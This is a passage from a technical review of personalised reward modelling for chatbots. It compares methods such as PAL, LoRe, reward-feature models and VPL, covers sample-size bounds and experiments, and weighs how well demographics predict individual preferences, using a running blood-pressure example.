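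The groups chose different subjects and noticed different faults. The MIT students asked about the assassination of Malcolm X and the history of the American South, and their labels emphasised slavery and Indigenous perspectives. The Indian professionals asked about ancient civilisations, colonial rule and Kashmir, and their labels emphasised religious and colonial bias. A fixed list of attributes containing "factual" and "harmless" would not have captured most of these differences.

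The pilot weakens the objection but does not remove it. Researchers still chose the application and invited the participants, who were not a representative sample. Some participants first gave labels such as "summary" and "introduction". Their labels expressed judgments about values only after the researchers improved the training, so an open process also needs instruction. Soni and colleagues did not train a model on the criteria, so it is unknown whether these criteria predict choices better than standard ones. Any project that starts with an open list also has to shorten it, as the Montreal project did when it reduced 634 concepts to six.

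The pilot also exposed a problem with assuming that everyone shares the same φ and differs only in w. When the MIT students labelled the same short answer about the history of Thanksgiving, some called it "factual" or "neutral but nuanced" and others "incomplete" or "racially biased". Both groups used the word "bias", but for different things. In Montreal, too, participants with mobility difficulties typically gave images lower scores for accessibility or safety. If a developer averages such scores into a single value of φ, no choice of weights can recover the disagreement. Soni and colleagues recommend having participants define each criterion with examples, which would split "bias" into several criteria. If people still disagree about the same response, the developer has to keep separate scores for each group and needs enough raters in every group to estimate them.

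## The case for learning latent features from comparisons

A developer can avoid disputes over what "bias" means by not asking anyone to use the word. If two groups mean different things by it, they will tend to choose differently when one response is biased in the first sense and the other in the second. From enough of these choices, an algorithm can learn a separate feature for each sense without a definition of either. Latent-feature models rely on this idea, treating comparisons as the only evidence about people and learning both φ and w from them.

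Barreto and colleagues require only one addition to an ordinary preference dataset, a rater ID on each comparison. This number links the comparison to the same person's other comparisons without revealing who the person is. The developer doesn't need anyone's age, role or reasons.

### Choosing without explaining

People often can't fully explain why they prefer one response to another, as Barreto and colleagues point out, and they may not know some of the features behind their choices. But they can pick the better of two responses without explaining why. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds that people may find it hard to say precisely what weights they want. Ana may know that she values detail more than plain language, but she is unlikely to know that she values it three times as much.

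Defenders of elicitation reply that considered judgements can be better evidence than quick choices. This is a reason to collect comparisons carefully, since a developer can fit a latent-feature model to choices people make after a discussion as easily as to hurried ones.

In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to what they call a top-down approach, in which a system's designer decides how many dimensions of preference matter and what they are, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They argue that real preferences are more complex than such lists, especially on subjective matters. Bose and colleagues similarly object that sorting people by demographics or personality can hide variation within each category. Treating Ana as a typical patient is an example.

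Instructions to raters can impose the designer's criteria too. The rubric for Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of choices between generated images, covers an image's beauty and its fit to the prompt. Chen and colleagues report only 701 disagreements among the 12,487 training pairs that different people had judged, and none in the validation and test sets. In their view, data collected under a strict rubric reflect the rubric's criteria instead of the raters' preferences. This also limits latent-feature models, which cannot learn differences between raters that the instructions have removed from the data.

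Learning from pooled choices can also make each new user cheap to model. A film service can guess what a new customer will like from a few ratings, because earlier customers with similar tastes have rated many other films. Bose and colleagues build on a version of this technique for comparisons, collaborative ranking. Imagine a table with a row for each person and a column for each response, where each cell holds that person's reward for that response. Each person has compared only a few responses, so the data say nothing about most cells. But if people differ only in how they weigh a few features, every row is a combination of a few shared rows:

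P = WR

W holds each person's weights, and R holds each response's value on each feature. The developer estimates both from the available comparisons, then multiplies them to fill in the rest of P.

Sharing features can greatly reduce the number of parameters to estimate. Suppose an existing reward model describes each response with 4,096 numbers, as in the experiments of Bose and colleagues. Giving each of 1,500 people a separate weight on every number means estimating about 6.1 million weights. Eight shared features require 32,768 numbers to define the features and 12,000 weights for the people, plus eight weights for each newcomer.

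This scheme needs one change to work for chatbots. A table can have a column for every film in a catalogue, but there are too many possible prompts and responses to give each one a column. Latent-feature models therefore replace R with a function that computes the features of any response, including those that nobody has judged.

### The ideal point model

In 1950, the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed treating preferences as distances. In his ideal point model, people and responses occupy the same space. Each person has an ideal position *a*, and likes a response more the closer it lies to that position:

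P(y preferred to y′) = h(‖φ(y′) − a‖² − ‖φ(y) − a‖²)

The double bars with the exponent denote squared distance, and h turns a difference into a probability. If h is the logistic function σ, this is the Bradley–Terry model with the negative squared distance as the reward.

In the blood-pressure example, let the patients' ideal point be (1, 0), where response A lies, and the clinicians' (0, 1), where B lies. Let Ana's be (0.25, 0.75). Her squared distance from A is 1.125 and from B it is 0.125, so she prefers A with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. Her weights of (0.5, 1.5) gave the same figure. Expanding the squares shows why:

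‖φ(y′) − a‖² − ‖φ(y) − a‖² = (φ(y) − φ(y′))·2a + ‖φ(y′)‖² − ‖φ(y)‖²

The first term on the right is the linear model with weights 2a. The other two terms are the same for everybody, and they cancel when the responses are A and B.

They don't cancel for a response that is both plain and detailed, at (1, 1). The linear model gives this combined response the same reward as A for a typical patient, whose weight on detail is zero. In the ideal point model, A lies on the patients' ideal point and the combined response does not, so patients prefer A with probability 0.73. Under the same model, Ana prefers B to the combined response with probability 0.62, whereas the linear model predicts that she prefers the combined response. The ideal point model therefore suits qualities that a response can have too much of. Choices between A and B alone can't show which model is right.

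### PAL's prototypes and mixture weights

Coombs's model assumes a known measure of distance, and fitting a separate ideal point for each person takes many comparisons. PAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, learns the distance from everyone's data and builds all the ideal points from K shared prototypes. The first of its two versions, PAL-A, uses the formula

r_i(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_i)‖², where a_i = λ_i1·p_1 + … + λ_iK·p_K

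The function f is a neural network that all users share. It maps responses and ideal points into a space where distance reflects how similar two responses seem to people. The prototypes p_1 to p_K are typical preference patterns, and the mixture weights λ_i1 to λ_iK give the share of each prototype in person i. The weights cannot be negative, and they add up to 1 for each person.

Ana is 25% patient prototype and 75% clinician prototype, which puts her ideal point at 0.25 × (1, 0) + 0.75 × (0, 1) = (0.25, 0.75). Mixing the feature weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the same proportions gives her weights of (0.5, 1.5). On a form she would tick "patient", but her choices place her closer to the clinicians. The algorithm doesn't name the prototypes, so a developer who wants names has to supply them. Different sets of features can also fit the same choices equally well.

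PAL-B lets the ideal depend on the prompt:

r_i(x, y) = f(y)·(λ_i1·g_1(x) + … + λ_iK·g_K(x))

Here each prototype is a function g_k that turns a prompt into a description of the response this prototype favours. The same prototype can favour plain language in answers about medicine and exact figures in answers about tax. Ana's mixture weights stay the same for every prompt. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default, because PAL-A can take more engineering effort to train well.

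Training starts from random values for the shared networks and for everyone's mixture weights. The algorithm draws a batch of comparisons from the pooled data. For each comparison, it combines the prototypes using the person's mixture weights, computes the rewards of the two responses and measures the loss. It then adjusts all the values slightly to lower the loss and draws another batch. Everyone's comparisons help train the shared networks, but only Ana's comparisons directly change her mixture weights.

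If Ana arrives after training has ended, the developer freezes the shared parts and estimates only her mixture weights. Suppose she judges ten pairs like A and B and picks the plain response three times. Someone with a share λ of the patient prototype picks the plain response with probability σ(4λ − 2). This equals 0.3 when λ is 0.29, which is close to her true share of 0.25. She could plausibly have picked the plain response two or four times instead, and the estimate would then have been 0.15 or 0.40. Before she has judged any pairs, the developer can give her the average mixture of earlier users, which Chen and colleagues compare to the recommendations that Netflix shows to new accounts.

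### Reward bases and reward features

Multiplying out the PAL-B formula gives a sum of terms λ_ik·(g_k(x)·f(y)). The part in brackets is a complete reward function, and people differ only in how they mix these functions. Bose and colleagues observe that PAL-B is therefore a special case of a simpler design, which they call LoRe, for low-rank reward modelling:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i·R(x, y), where R(x, y) = V·e(x, y)

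An existing reward model represents a response as e(x, y), a list of 4,096 numbers. The table V turns this list into K basis rewards. In the example, the basis rewards could be those of the average patient and the average clinician, which are (2, 0) for response A and (0, 2) for B. Ana's mixture then gives A a reward of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and B a reward of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. With more data, a developer can replace V with a small neural network or also adjust the layers that produce e.

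Training finds V and everyone's mixture weights together, by minimising

Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_j log(1 + exp(−λ_i·(R(x_j, y_j) − R(x_j, y′_j))))

The inner sum runs over person i's n_i comparisons, where they preferred y_j to y′_j. Dividing by n_i gives everyone the same influence on the shared basis, however many comparisons they made. For a newcomer, the developer minimises the same loss over λ alone, with R fixed.

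Reward-feature models (RFMs), which Barreto and colleagues developed at about the same time, use the plain linear form φ(x, y)·w, with weights that can be positive or negative. Training also adjusts the whole language model that computes φ. In their experiments, they used Gemma 1.1, a Google model with two billion parameters, and replaced its final layer with d outputs, one for each feature. The number d has to be large enough to capture how raters differ, but if it is too large, the model can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, with no common features for new users. When the features are frozen, the loss has no false minima where the fitting could get stuck, which makes the fit more reliable for a user who has supplied only a few comparisons.

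Free weights require more varied comparisons than mixture weights do. Ana's choices between A and B reveal only the difference between her two weights, so (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) fit those choices equally well. Telling these apart requires her to also judge a pair that differs only in plain language, such as B and the combined response. The two shares in a mixture of two prototypes add up to 1, which leaves one unknown, and choices between A and B are enough to estimate it.

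A reward model only scores responses, so the developer still has to produce text that scores well. The simplest method is to have a chatbot write several candidates and show the user the one with the highest reward. Bose and colleagues point to another method, which is to train one language model for each basis reward and combine the models according to the user's weights.

### Inferring a person with an encoder

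PAL, LoRe and RFM solve a small fitting problem for each new person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPL, which instead trains a neural network, the encoder, to infer a person's preferences from a few comparisons in one step. The encoder reads the person's comparisons C and outputs a probability distribution q(z | C), where z is a list of numbers representing whatever about the person affects their choices. A second network takes z as an input and computes the reward r(x, y, z), so the reward need not be a weighted sum of features.

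Ideally, training would maximise the probability of people's choices averaged over every possible z, but computing that average is intractable. Poddar and colleagues maximise a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

E[log P(choice | z)] − KL(q(z | C) ‖ p(z))

For the first term, the algorithm draws z from the encoder's distribution and checks how well the resulting rewards predict the person's choices. The second term penalises the distance between that distribution and p(z), a prior shared by everyone. The encoder therefore stays close to the prior unless departing from it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The effect is similar to partial pooling for small groups.

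The spread of q measures the model's uncertainty about a person. After two comparisons from Ana, many values of z may remain plausible, and the system can choose the next pair so that her answer rules out as many of them as possible. In simulated tasks, Poddar and colleagues found that choosing pairs this way adapted the model to a person with far fewer questions.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and the scale of the rewards can drift. If a user picks the plain response every time, weights of (20, 0) fit those choices even better than (2, 0), so the model may give one user rewards ten times larger than those of another whose preference is about as strong. These differences in scale distort the later tuning of a chatbot for many users. To keep the rewards within bounds, Poddar and colleagues use pairwise classification. Comparisons don't fix the level of the rewards either,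 so *PerSPL* (2026) centres each pair's scores on their mean. It then uses responses without preference labels to supplement a user's few comparisons.

The encoder and the shared basis can be used together. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a model that uses an encoder to infer a distribution for a new user from a small set of comparisons, then derives the user's weights on shared basis rewards from that distribution.

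### People outside the mixtures

The rules for mixture weights limit whom PAL and LoRe can represent. With prototypes at (2, 0) and (0, 2), every mixture lies on the line between them, so its two weights add up to 2 and it cannot match someone with weights (0, 3). The closest mixture is the pure clinician prototype, which predicts that this person picks A with probability 0.12, when the true probability is 0.05. The error is mild here because (0, 3) and (0, 2) rank all responses in the same order. The model only underestimates how strong the preference is, which matters if a developer has to weigh one person's preference against another's.

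The model is less accurate for Ben, the patient whose weights are (3.5, −1.5). He dislikes detail, and no mixture of the two prototypes puts a negative weight on it. The closest mixture is the patient prototype alone, which puts zero weight on detail. Ben picks response A over the combined response with probability 0.82, but the model predicts 0.5.

The region that mixtures can reach is the convex hull of the prototypes, which is a line segment for two prototypes and a triangle for three that don't lie on one line. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL does not generalise to newcomers outside the hull, and suggest learning new prototypes as users arrive. The hull also depends on whose comparisons were in the training data. If Ben's had been included, the algorithm could have placed a prototype at his position or beyond it.

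RFM has no such hull, because its weights are unconstrained. Two features can represent (0, 3), Ben, and anyone else who judges by plain language and detail. Barreto and colleagues consider the restriction in LoRe slight but potentially relevant. However, RFM still can't represent a preference for a quality that φ leaves out. If none of the raters cared whether a response cites its sources, their comparisons contained no signal for learning that feature, and no weights can express a newcomer's interest in it. Both limits mainly affect people whose preferences are rare in the training data, the people pluralistic alignment is most meant to serve.

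### How many comparisons, and from how many people

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical version of the claim that pooling makes individuals cheap to learn. Suppose that N people make n comparisons each, that D numbers describe each response, and that the map f in PAL-A is linear. With high probability, the expected loss of the trained model exceeds the lowest loss that any model with K prototypes can reach by at most an amount of the order of

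√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nn))

This leaves out constants and logarithms. The terms D² and KD come from learning the shared distance and the prototypes, and KN comes from learning everyone's mixture weights. Once N is at least on the order of D², the shared terms are divided among enough people that the expression shrinks to √(K/n). Each person then needs on the order of K comparisons. An earlier result by Gregory Canal and colleagues, for ideal points without prototypes, required on the order of D. With 5 prototypes and 4,096 numbers per response, the two requirements differ by a factor of about 800.

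The condition on N is hard to meet. If D is 4,096, D² is about 17 million, while Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators. The theorem also assumes that the responses in each comparison are random points on a sphere, which real responses are not. It explains why less data can be needed from each person, but developers can't use it to work out how many people to recruit.

For a newcomer, the bound has two parts:

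√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K/n)

The first part of the bound depends on how well the model's shared components carry over to new people, and only more people in the training data can reduce it. The second part falls as the newcomer makes more comparisons. The bound measures loss relative to the best model with K prototypes, so it does not guarantee good predictions for people outside the hull.

Barreto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming prototypes or any other form of reward. They scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1, and consider the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its expected loss on the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gap is no larger than

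(1 / 3N)·[g + √(g² + 18gN·(V_within / n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within is how much the loss varies across the comparisons of a typical rater, and V_between is how much the average loss varies from one rater to another. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first. Suppose that V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05:

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
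| 20 | 30 | 0.151 |
| 20 | unlimited | 0.148 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.049 |
| 600 | 1 | 0.027 |

Collecting unlimited comparisons from the same 20 people barely improves the guarantee, while spreading the original 600 comparisons over 100 people reduces the gap by two thirds.

For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each rater makes only one. That can't be the right design for a latent-feature model, because it would have almost no data for estimating each rater's weights. A sensible reading is that a developer should collect enough comparisons from each person to estimate their weights, and collect the rest from more people.

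### Tests on constructed disagreement

The main experiments with PAL and RFM use disagreement that researchers constructed. They test whether an algorithm can find a known difference, not whether real people differ in such ways.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of choices between two machine-written summaries of a Reddit post. They used a version in which a majority group always prefers the longer summary and a minority group always prefers the shorter one. PAL had two prototypes and received 10 comparisons from each new user. They mainly compared it with P-DPO, a method by Xinyu Li and colleagues that tunes a language model to its known users but treats every new user as a generic one.

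| Method | Accuracy for known users | Accuracy for new users |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without user information | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, one profile per user | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, five clusters of users | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-B, small network on a frozen model | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL-B, whole model trained | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The 36-point lead for new users compares a method that adapts to them with methods that don't. The task is also unusually easy to adapt to, because the only thing to discover about a newcomer is which of two groups they belong to. A developer could find that out by asking whether they like long or short summaries. On choices that the dataset's real raters made themselves, Bose and colleagues measured PAL at 64–65% for new users, against 60–64% for a single shared model. (Researchers dispute the accuracy that the same paper reports for LoRe.)

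Chen and colleagues added disagreement to Pick-a-Pic because the dataset contained almost none. To make their Pick-a-Filter dataset, they applied colour filters to the images and created one group that prefers red tones and another that prefers blue. When the number of filtered pairs equalled the number of original ones, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, against 75.4% for a model that ignores the user. On the original Pick-a-Pic images, PAL also beat the best earlier model, by 70.5% to 68.0%, but it did so even with a single prototype, so modelling disagreement can't explain that gain.

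Barreto and colleagues built a harder test from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts with pairs of responses. They defined 13 properties that a program can compute, such as length, the share of adverbs, and the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each artificial user likes or dislikes each property and always picks the response with the higher total score on those likes and dislikes. This allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different users. In the main setting, 60 of them supplied the training data, and another 500 were used as new users. The algorithm had no access to the 13 properties, so the RFM had to learn its own 32 features.

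| Comparisons from each newcomer | RFM accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled model that ignores the user, and so needs no comparisons from a newcomer, reached 62.6% accuracy. Ten comparisons were enough for the RFM to beat it, but with five or fewer the RFM did worse. This is unsurprising, because many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes can explain five choices. Accuracy rose with the number of training users, as the theory predicts. However, the test suits the RFM, because the artificial users add up properties just as the RFM adds up features.

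Newer methods try to improve performance over the first few comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains the reward model specifically to adapt from few examples. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, 2026) studies a tutoring system that starts with no data. After each completed session, the system updates its estimate of which mixtures of users exist and uses it as the starting point for the next student. A language model simulates the students in this benchmark.

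Barreto and colleagues also tested how much the rater IDs contribute. They froze the pooled model's features and fitted separate weights to each newcomer's ten comparisons. Accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as with no adaptation. At least in this setting, then, a developer can't simply add personal weights to an existing reward model, because features learned without rater IDs don't capture how people differ.

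RFM and VPL performed about equally (61.6% and 61.5%) on a simpler task that Poddar and colleagues designed. Each of its four artificial raters judges by a single score that GPT-4 assigned, such as honesty, and the test covers only raters from the training data. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses this task, now called UF-P-4, along with a two-rater version and PersonalLLM, which simulates users by combining reward models. It describes all three as widely used.

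Barreto and colleagues came closer to real preferences by using published reward models in place of users. Developers had trained these models on human choices, so each one reflects the average preferences of a real group. Because the models mostly agree, they kept only the examples on which at least three models differed from the majority. They trained the RFM on all but one of the models and adapted it to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. The RFM matched or beat the pooled model in most cases.

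An alternative to these methods is to show a general-purpose chatbot a user's past choices and ask it to predict the next one. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices by each artificial user, and both did little better than chance. The researchers suspect that the chatbots ignored the examples and relied on their own idea of a good answer, which has little to do with the properties that defined these users, such as the share of adverbs. When they defined a user by GPT-4's helpfulness scores instead, Gemini predicted 63.4% of choices correctly with no examples and 62.0% with ten. Both chatbots date from 2024 and have been replaced by much stronger models, so these results are weak evidence of what prompting can do now. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests a chatbot that receives a written persona derived from the user's choices, but that chatbot is Llama-3.1-8B,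 a small model also from 2024.

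## How well attributes predict preferences

Descriptors help a developer start modelling new users' preferences, but how much they help depends on how much of people's disagreement they can predict. Most of the evidence comes from annotation tasks, in which several people, called annotators or raters, judge the same text, for example by rating how offensive a Reddit comment is on a five-point scale. Rating one text differs from choosing between two chatbot responses, which affects how far some of the results apply to chatbot preferences.

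### Three measures of prediction

Variance explained, or R², compares predictions that use people's attributes with predictions that give everyone the average:

R² = 1 − (squared error using attributes) / (squared error using the average)

It is 0 if the attributes don't help at all and 1 if they make every prediction exact.

To measure the attributes' predictive information, researchers train one model on the text alone and another on the text plus the attributes. They test both on new data, using the loss defined in the first section, and subtract the second model's loss from the first's.

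The simplest measure is the gain in accuracy, or in a similar score, over a model that receives only the text.

The table applies all three to the choice between responses A and B in the blood-pressure example, with equal numbers of patients and clinicians.

| Share preferring response A | R² | Predictive information | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% of patients, 12% of clinicians | 58% | 0.33 | 38 points |
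| 60% of patients, 40% of clinicians | 4% | 0.02 | 10 points |

The first row shows the case where every user has exactly the average weights of their group. The group label then accounts for every difference between users, yet R² is only 58% because each person's choices are partly random. A low R² therefore doesn't prove that a descriptor has missed something about people. Figures from different measures are also not comparable: in the second row, the same data give an R² of 4%, which sounds negligible, and a gain of 10 points, which sounds useful.

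### Annotation tasks and elections

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured the variance explained in ten annotation datasets. For each one they fitted a regression of this form:

y_ij = μ + β·a_i + u_j + ε_ij

Here y_ij is the rating that person i gave to text j, and μ is the overall average. The list a_i contains the person's descriptors, and β is the effect of each descriptor on the rating. The term u_j is the text's own effect, since some comments strike nearly everyone as offensive, and ε_ij is the residual. Descriptors explain the share of the variance that comes from β·a_i.

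Hu and Collier give the range as 1.4% to 10.6%, although their table also lists one dataset, of social acceptability ratings, at 0.5%. For comparison, they ran a similar regression on how 2,728 Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, using the American National Election Studies survey. The table shows that result and five of the ten datasets. The last column is a further calculation from their figures that excludes variance due to the text, which the election survey doesn't have because all the voters answered the same question.

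| Task | Descriptors | Text | Remainder | Descriptors' share without the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% | 2.5% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% | 4% |
| Social bias in online posts | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% | 11% |
| Irony in online replies | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% | 11% |
| Toxicity of online comments | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% | 14% |
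| Presidential vote | 71.9% | none | 28.1% | 72% |

Removing the text makes the comparison fairer but narrows the gap only slightly. None of the ten annotation datasets exceeds 15% without the text.

Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in the descriptors. The election regression used people's attitudes and behaviour as well as their demographics, and someone's political attitudes are close to a statement of how they will vote. Most of the annotation datasets record only standard demographics such as age and gender.

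The rest probably comes from the subject. Hu and Collier suggest that polarisation has made American voters more predictable, because people increasingly vote the way their social groups do. Judging whether a tweet is hateful leaves more room for personal interpretation, and no party or movement provides a ready answer. Professionals also write and test survey questions to remove ambiguity, whereas a social media post may be ambiguous and readers may interpret it differently.

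Descriptors predict answers to some political questions much better than others. In the same survey, R² was 66% for whether people approved of the president's handling of the economy, but only 24% for whether gay and lesbian couples should be allowed to adopt and 22% for laws that let officials check the immigration status of suspects. Descriptors seem to work best when the question comes close to asking people which political side they are on. None of these datasets records roles such as "patient" or "clinician", so it is unknown whether those roles work this well for medical answers.

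The low figures also may not carry over to preferences, because the regression gives each descriptor a single effect that is the same for every text. If women rate every response as slightly more toxic than men do, R² rises, but the shift cancels out when a woman compares two responses. Conversely, if patients favour plain responses and clinicians favour detailed ones, both groups may give the same average rating across a mixed set of responses. The regression would then find no effect of role, even though the groups have opposite preferences. The formula w = Γa can represent that difference, because it lets a descriptor change the weight on each feature.

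Hu and Collier describe their regression as a weak baseline for language models, partly because it ignores combinations of descriptors. They also tested language models by describing a person in the prompt and asking how that person would answer. On 21 questions from the election survey, one of the best models captured about 81% of the variance that the regression explained. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models often captured almost none. These models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023 and had no training on the task.

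### Descriptors as identifiers

Training could teach a language model connections between descriptors and judgments that it doesn't make by itself. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators. The ratings came from five existing datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to predict each individual rating, and varied what it received along with the text:

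- nothing else
- the annotator's age, gender, race and education
- an arbitrary ID number for the annotator
- both the descriptors and the ID number

The first test of the models used new texts, but the annotators had rated other texts in the training data. The second test used new annotators. The score was macro-average F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each point on the rating scale and then weights all points equally. Each result is an average over 30 training runs.

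For familiar annotators, descriptors improved the predictions on all five tasks. The ID number improved them much more, and adding descriptors to the ID number made no substantial difference. For new annotators, descriptors barely improved the predictions.

The descriptors did not help with new annotators, as they should have if the model had learned how age or race affects judgments. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that it had instead used the descriptors to recognise individuals. Suppose the training data contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, and she rates most comments as offensive. A model can learn to predict high ratings for this combination. It will then predict her other ratings well, but its predictions for another woman who fits the description will be unreliable.

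To check this, they compared annotators whose combination of descriptors was unique in the test data with annotators who shared a common combination. The gains were largest for annotators with unique combinations, while those with common combinations showed no consistent or substantial gains.

Adding descriptors can clearly improve a preference model's predictions on new texts from the same people, even if the model has learned nothing about groups, so the developer has to test it on new people. More detailed descriptors make the problem worse, because many combinations then fit only one person.

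At least some of the variance that descriptors leave unexplained must come from stable differences between individuals, like Ana's deviation from other patients. If all of it were random, adding the annotators' ID numbers could not have improved the model's predictions. The models with ID numbers were also better at reproducing the spread of ratings on texts the annotators disagreed about.

All the annotators in this study were in the United States, and the researchers used only four descriptors. They also report that findings differ between studies. In a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues, descriptors improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse.

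### Past judgments, written values and demographics

An ID number works only for people in the training data. For a new person, the alternative is to give the model a few of their past judgments or a summary of them. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much predictive information the judgments and the summary each contain, compared with demographics.

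A value profile is a short description, in ordinary language, of the values that seem to lie behind someone's ratings. For example, one profile from a dataset on toxic conversations includes the phrase "High tolerance for offensive language". The researchers produced each profile by showing a language model some of a person's ratings and asking it to infer the person's values. A second model, Gemma 2 9B, then predicted the person's other ratings from the profile. For comparison, the researchers trained separate versions of the second model to predict ratings from demographics, from the past ratings themselves, and without any information about the person. In each run they trained on half the raters and tested on the other half, so the results apply to new people.

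The study used six datasets and based its main conclusions on the four with more than 30,000 ratings. A person's past ratings generally contained the most predictive information, followed by value profiles, which summarise those ratings, and then demographics. The share of information a profile preserves is its predictive information divided by that of the ratings it summarises. Suppose the prediction loss is 0.60 with no information about the person, 0.50 with their past ratings and 0.53 with the profile. The ratings reduce the loss by 0.10 and the profile reduces it by 0.07, so the profile preserves 70% of the information. In all four large datasets, the profiles that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote preserved more than 70%.

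The exception to the ranking is OpinionQA, a dataset of US opinion surveys, where demographics predicted answers better than value profiles did. Sorensen and colleagues attribute this to political affiliation, which they counted as a demographic. On the other datasets, demographics mostly gave a small and statistically insignificant benefit. This difference between datasets matches the contrast between elections and annotation tasks in the regressions, although the method and test differ. Giving the model both the profile and the demographics usually produced the best predictions, so the two don't contain exactly the same information.

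Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to divide people into groups. An algorithm chose a small set from 100 candidate profiles to minimize the loss when each person was assigned to the best-fitting profile in the set. Two groups preserved 51% of the usable information on OpinionQA and 60% on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. The OpinionQA groups largely matched people's political ideology, even though the algorithm had no access to it. The main division among the DICES raters was how sensitive they were to toxicity in general. These groups cut across every demographic category, so a developer who had asked the raters only for demographics would have missed this division.

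Three features of the study limit what the ranking can settle:

1. A language model wrote the profiles from people's ratings. The study doesn't show how well people's own descriptions of their values would predict their ratings, although Sorensen and colleagues suggest asking for them.
2. One of the four large datasets, ValuePrism, contains no individual people. It consists of judgments about whether an action is right according to a particular value, right or duty, and the researchers treated each of these as a rater.
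3. Only one of the six datasets, PRISM, contains preferences between chatbot responses. It supplied about 8,000 comparisons, too few for precise results.

The groups in PRISM are still relevant to the running example. Some of their profiles describe people who like simplicity, and others describe people who like nuanced and comprehensive answers, which is close to the division between plain language and detail.

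When a person has not yet judged anything, their attributes are the only information available for predicting their preferences. Attributes can help when the subject is politically divided, but the results from *Beyond Demographics* suggest that they help little on most other subjects.

### Group averages and individual predictions

Groups can still differ in their preferences. In the second row of the first table, 60% of patients and 40% of clinicians prefer response A. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 percentage points, so a survey would easily detect the 20-point gap. Yet the label explains only 4% of the variance, and a chatbot that gives A to every patient gives 40% of them the response they don't prefer.

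Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain this by splitting each judgment into three parts:

judgment = baseline for the text + deviation linked to the person's descriptors + residual

The residual averages zero and contains everything that descriptors can't predict, including both stable personal differences and random inconsistency. Suppose a model predicts the average judgment of n people, and their residuals are independent with variance σ². The expected squared error is then

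(error in the first two parts) + σ²/n

Descriptors can reduce only the first term. For a single person, the second term is usually much larger and hides the improvement. Averaging over many people makes the second term small.

This effect is strong in the example, where σ² among patients is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Without the label, the model predicts that half of them prefer A, which is off by 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the squared error. With the label, it correctly predicts 60%.

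| Number of patients in the average | Squared error without label | Squared error with label | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.0124 | 0.0024 | 81% |

The label removes the same 0.01 of error in every row, so it is equally informative throughout, and only the other error shrinks. The 60% is therefore relevant to a hospital that has to choose one standard leaflet for all its patients, but the label is of very little help to a chatbot answering Ana.

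Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in three datasets of offensiveness judgments. They prompted nine language models and trained four, with and without the annotators' descriptors. Adding descriptors barely changed how well the models predicted individual judgments. Balanced accuracy, which weights both possible answers equally, stayed at about 0.59 for the prompted models and fell slightly for the trained ones. But descriptors did improve predictions of a demographic group's average judgment. The squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.230 in the prompted models and from 0.198 to 0.179 in the trained ones.

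The underlying effects were small. No single descriptor explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people who judged the same text. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two people from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

The largest gains came when the researchers averaged over all the annotators of a text. When the models also reasoned about how the descriptors might matter, the squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128 with prompting and from 0.120 to 0.075 with training. The formula alone doesn't explain why these gains were larger than those for separate groups. In the patient example, a model without labels already predicts correctly that half of all users prefer A. But descriptors also improved the models' estimates of how a broad crowd would judge the text, which shouldn't depend on who the individual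 annotator is. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from reading the text better, which doesn't show that the models understood differences between groups.

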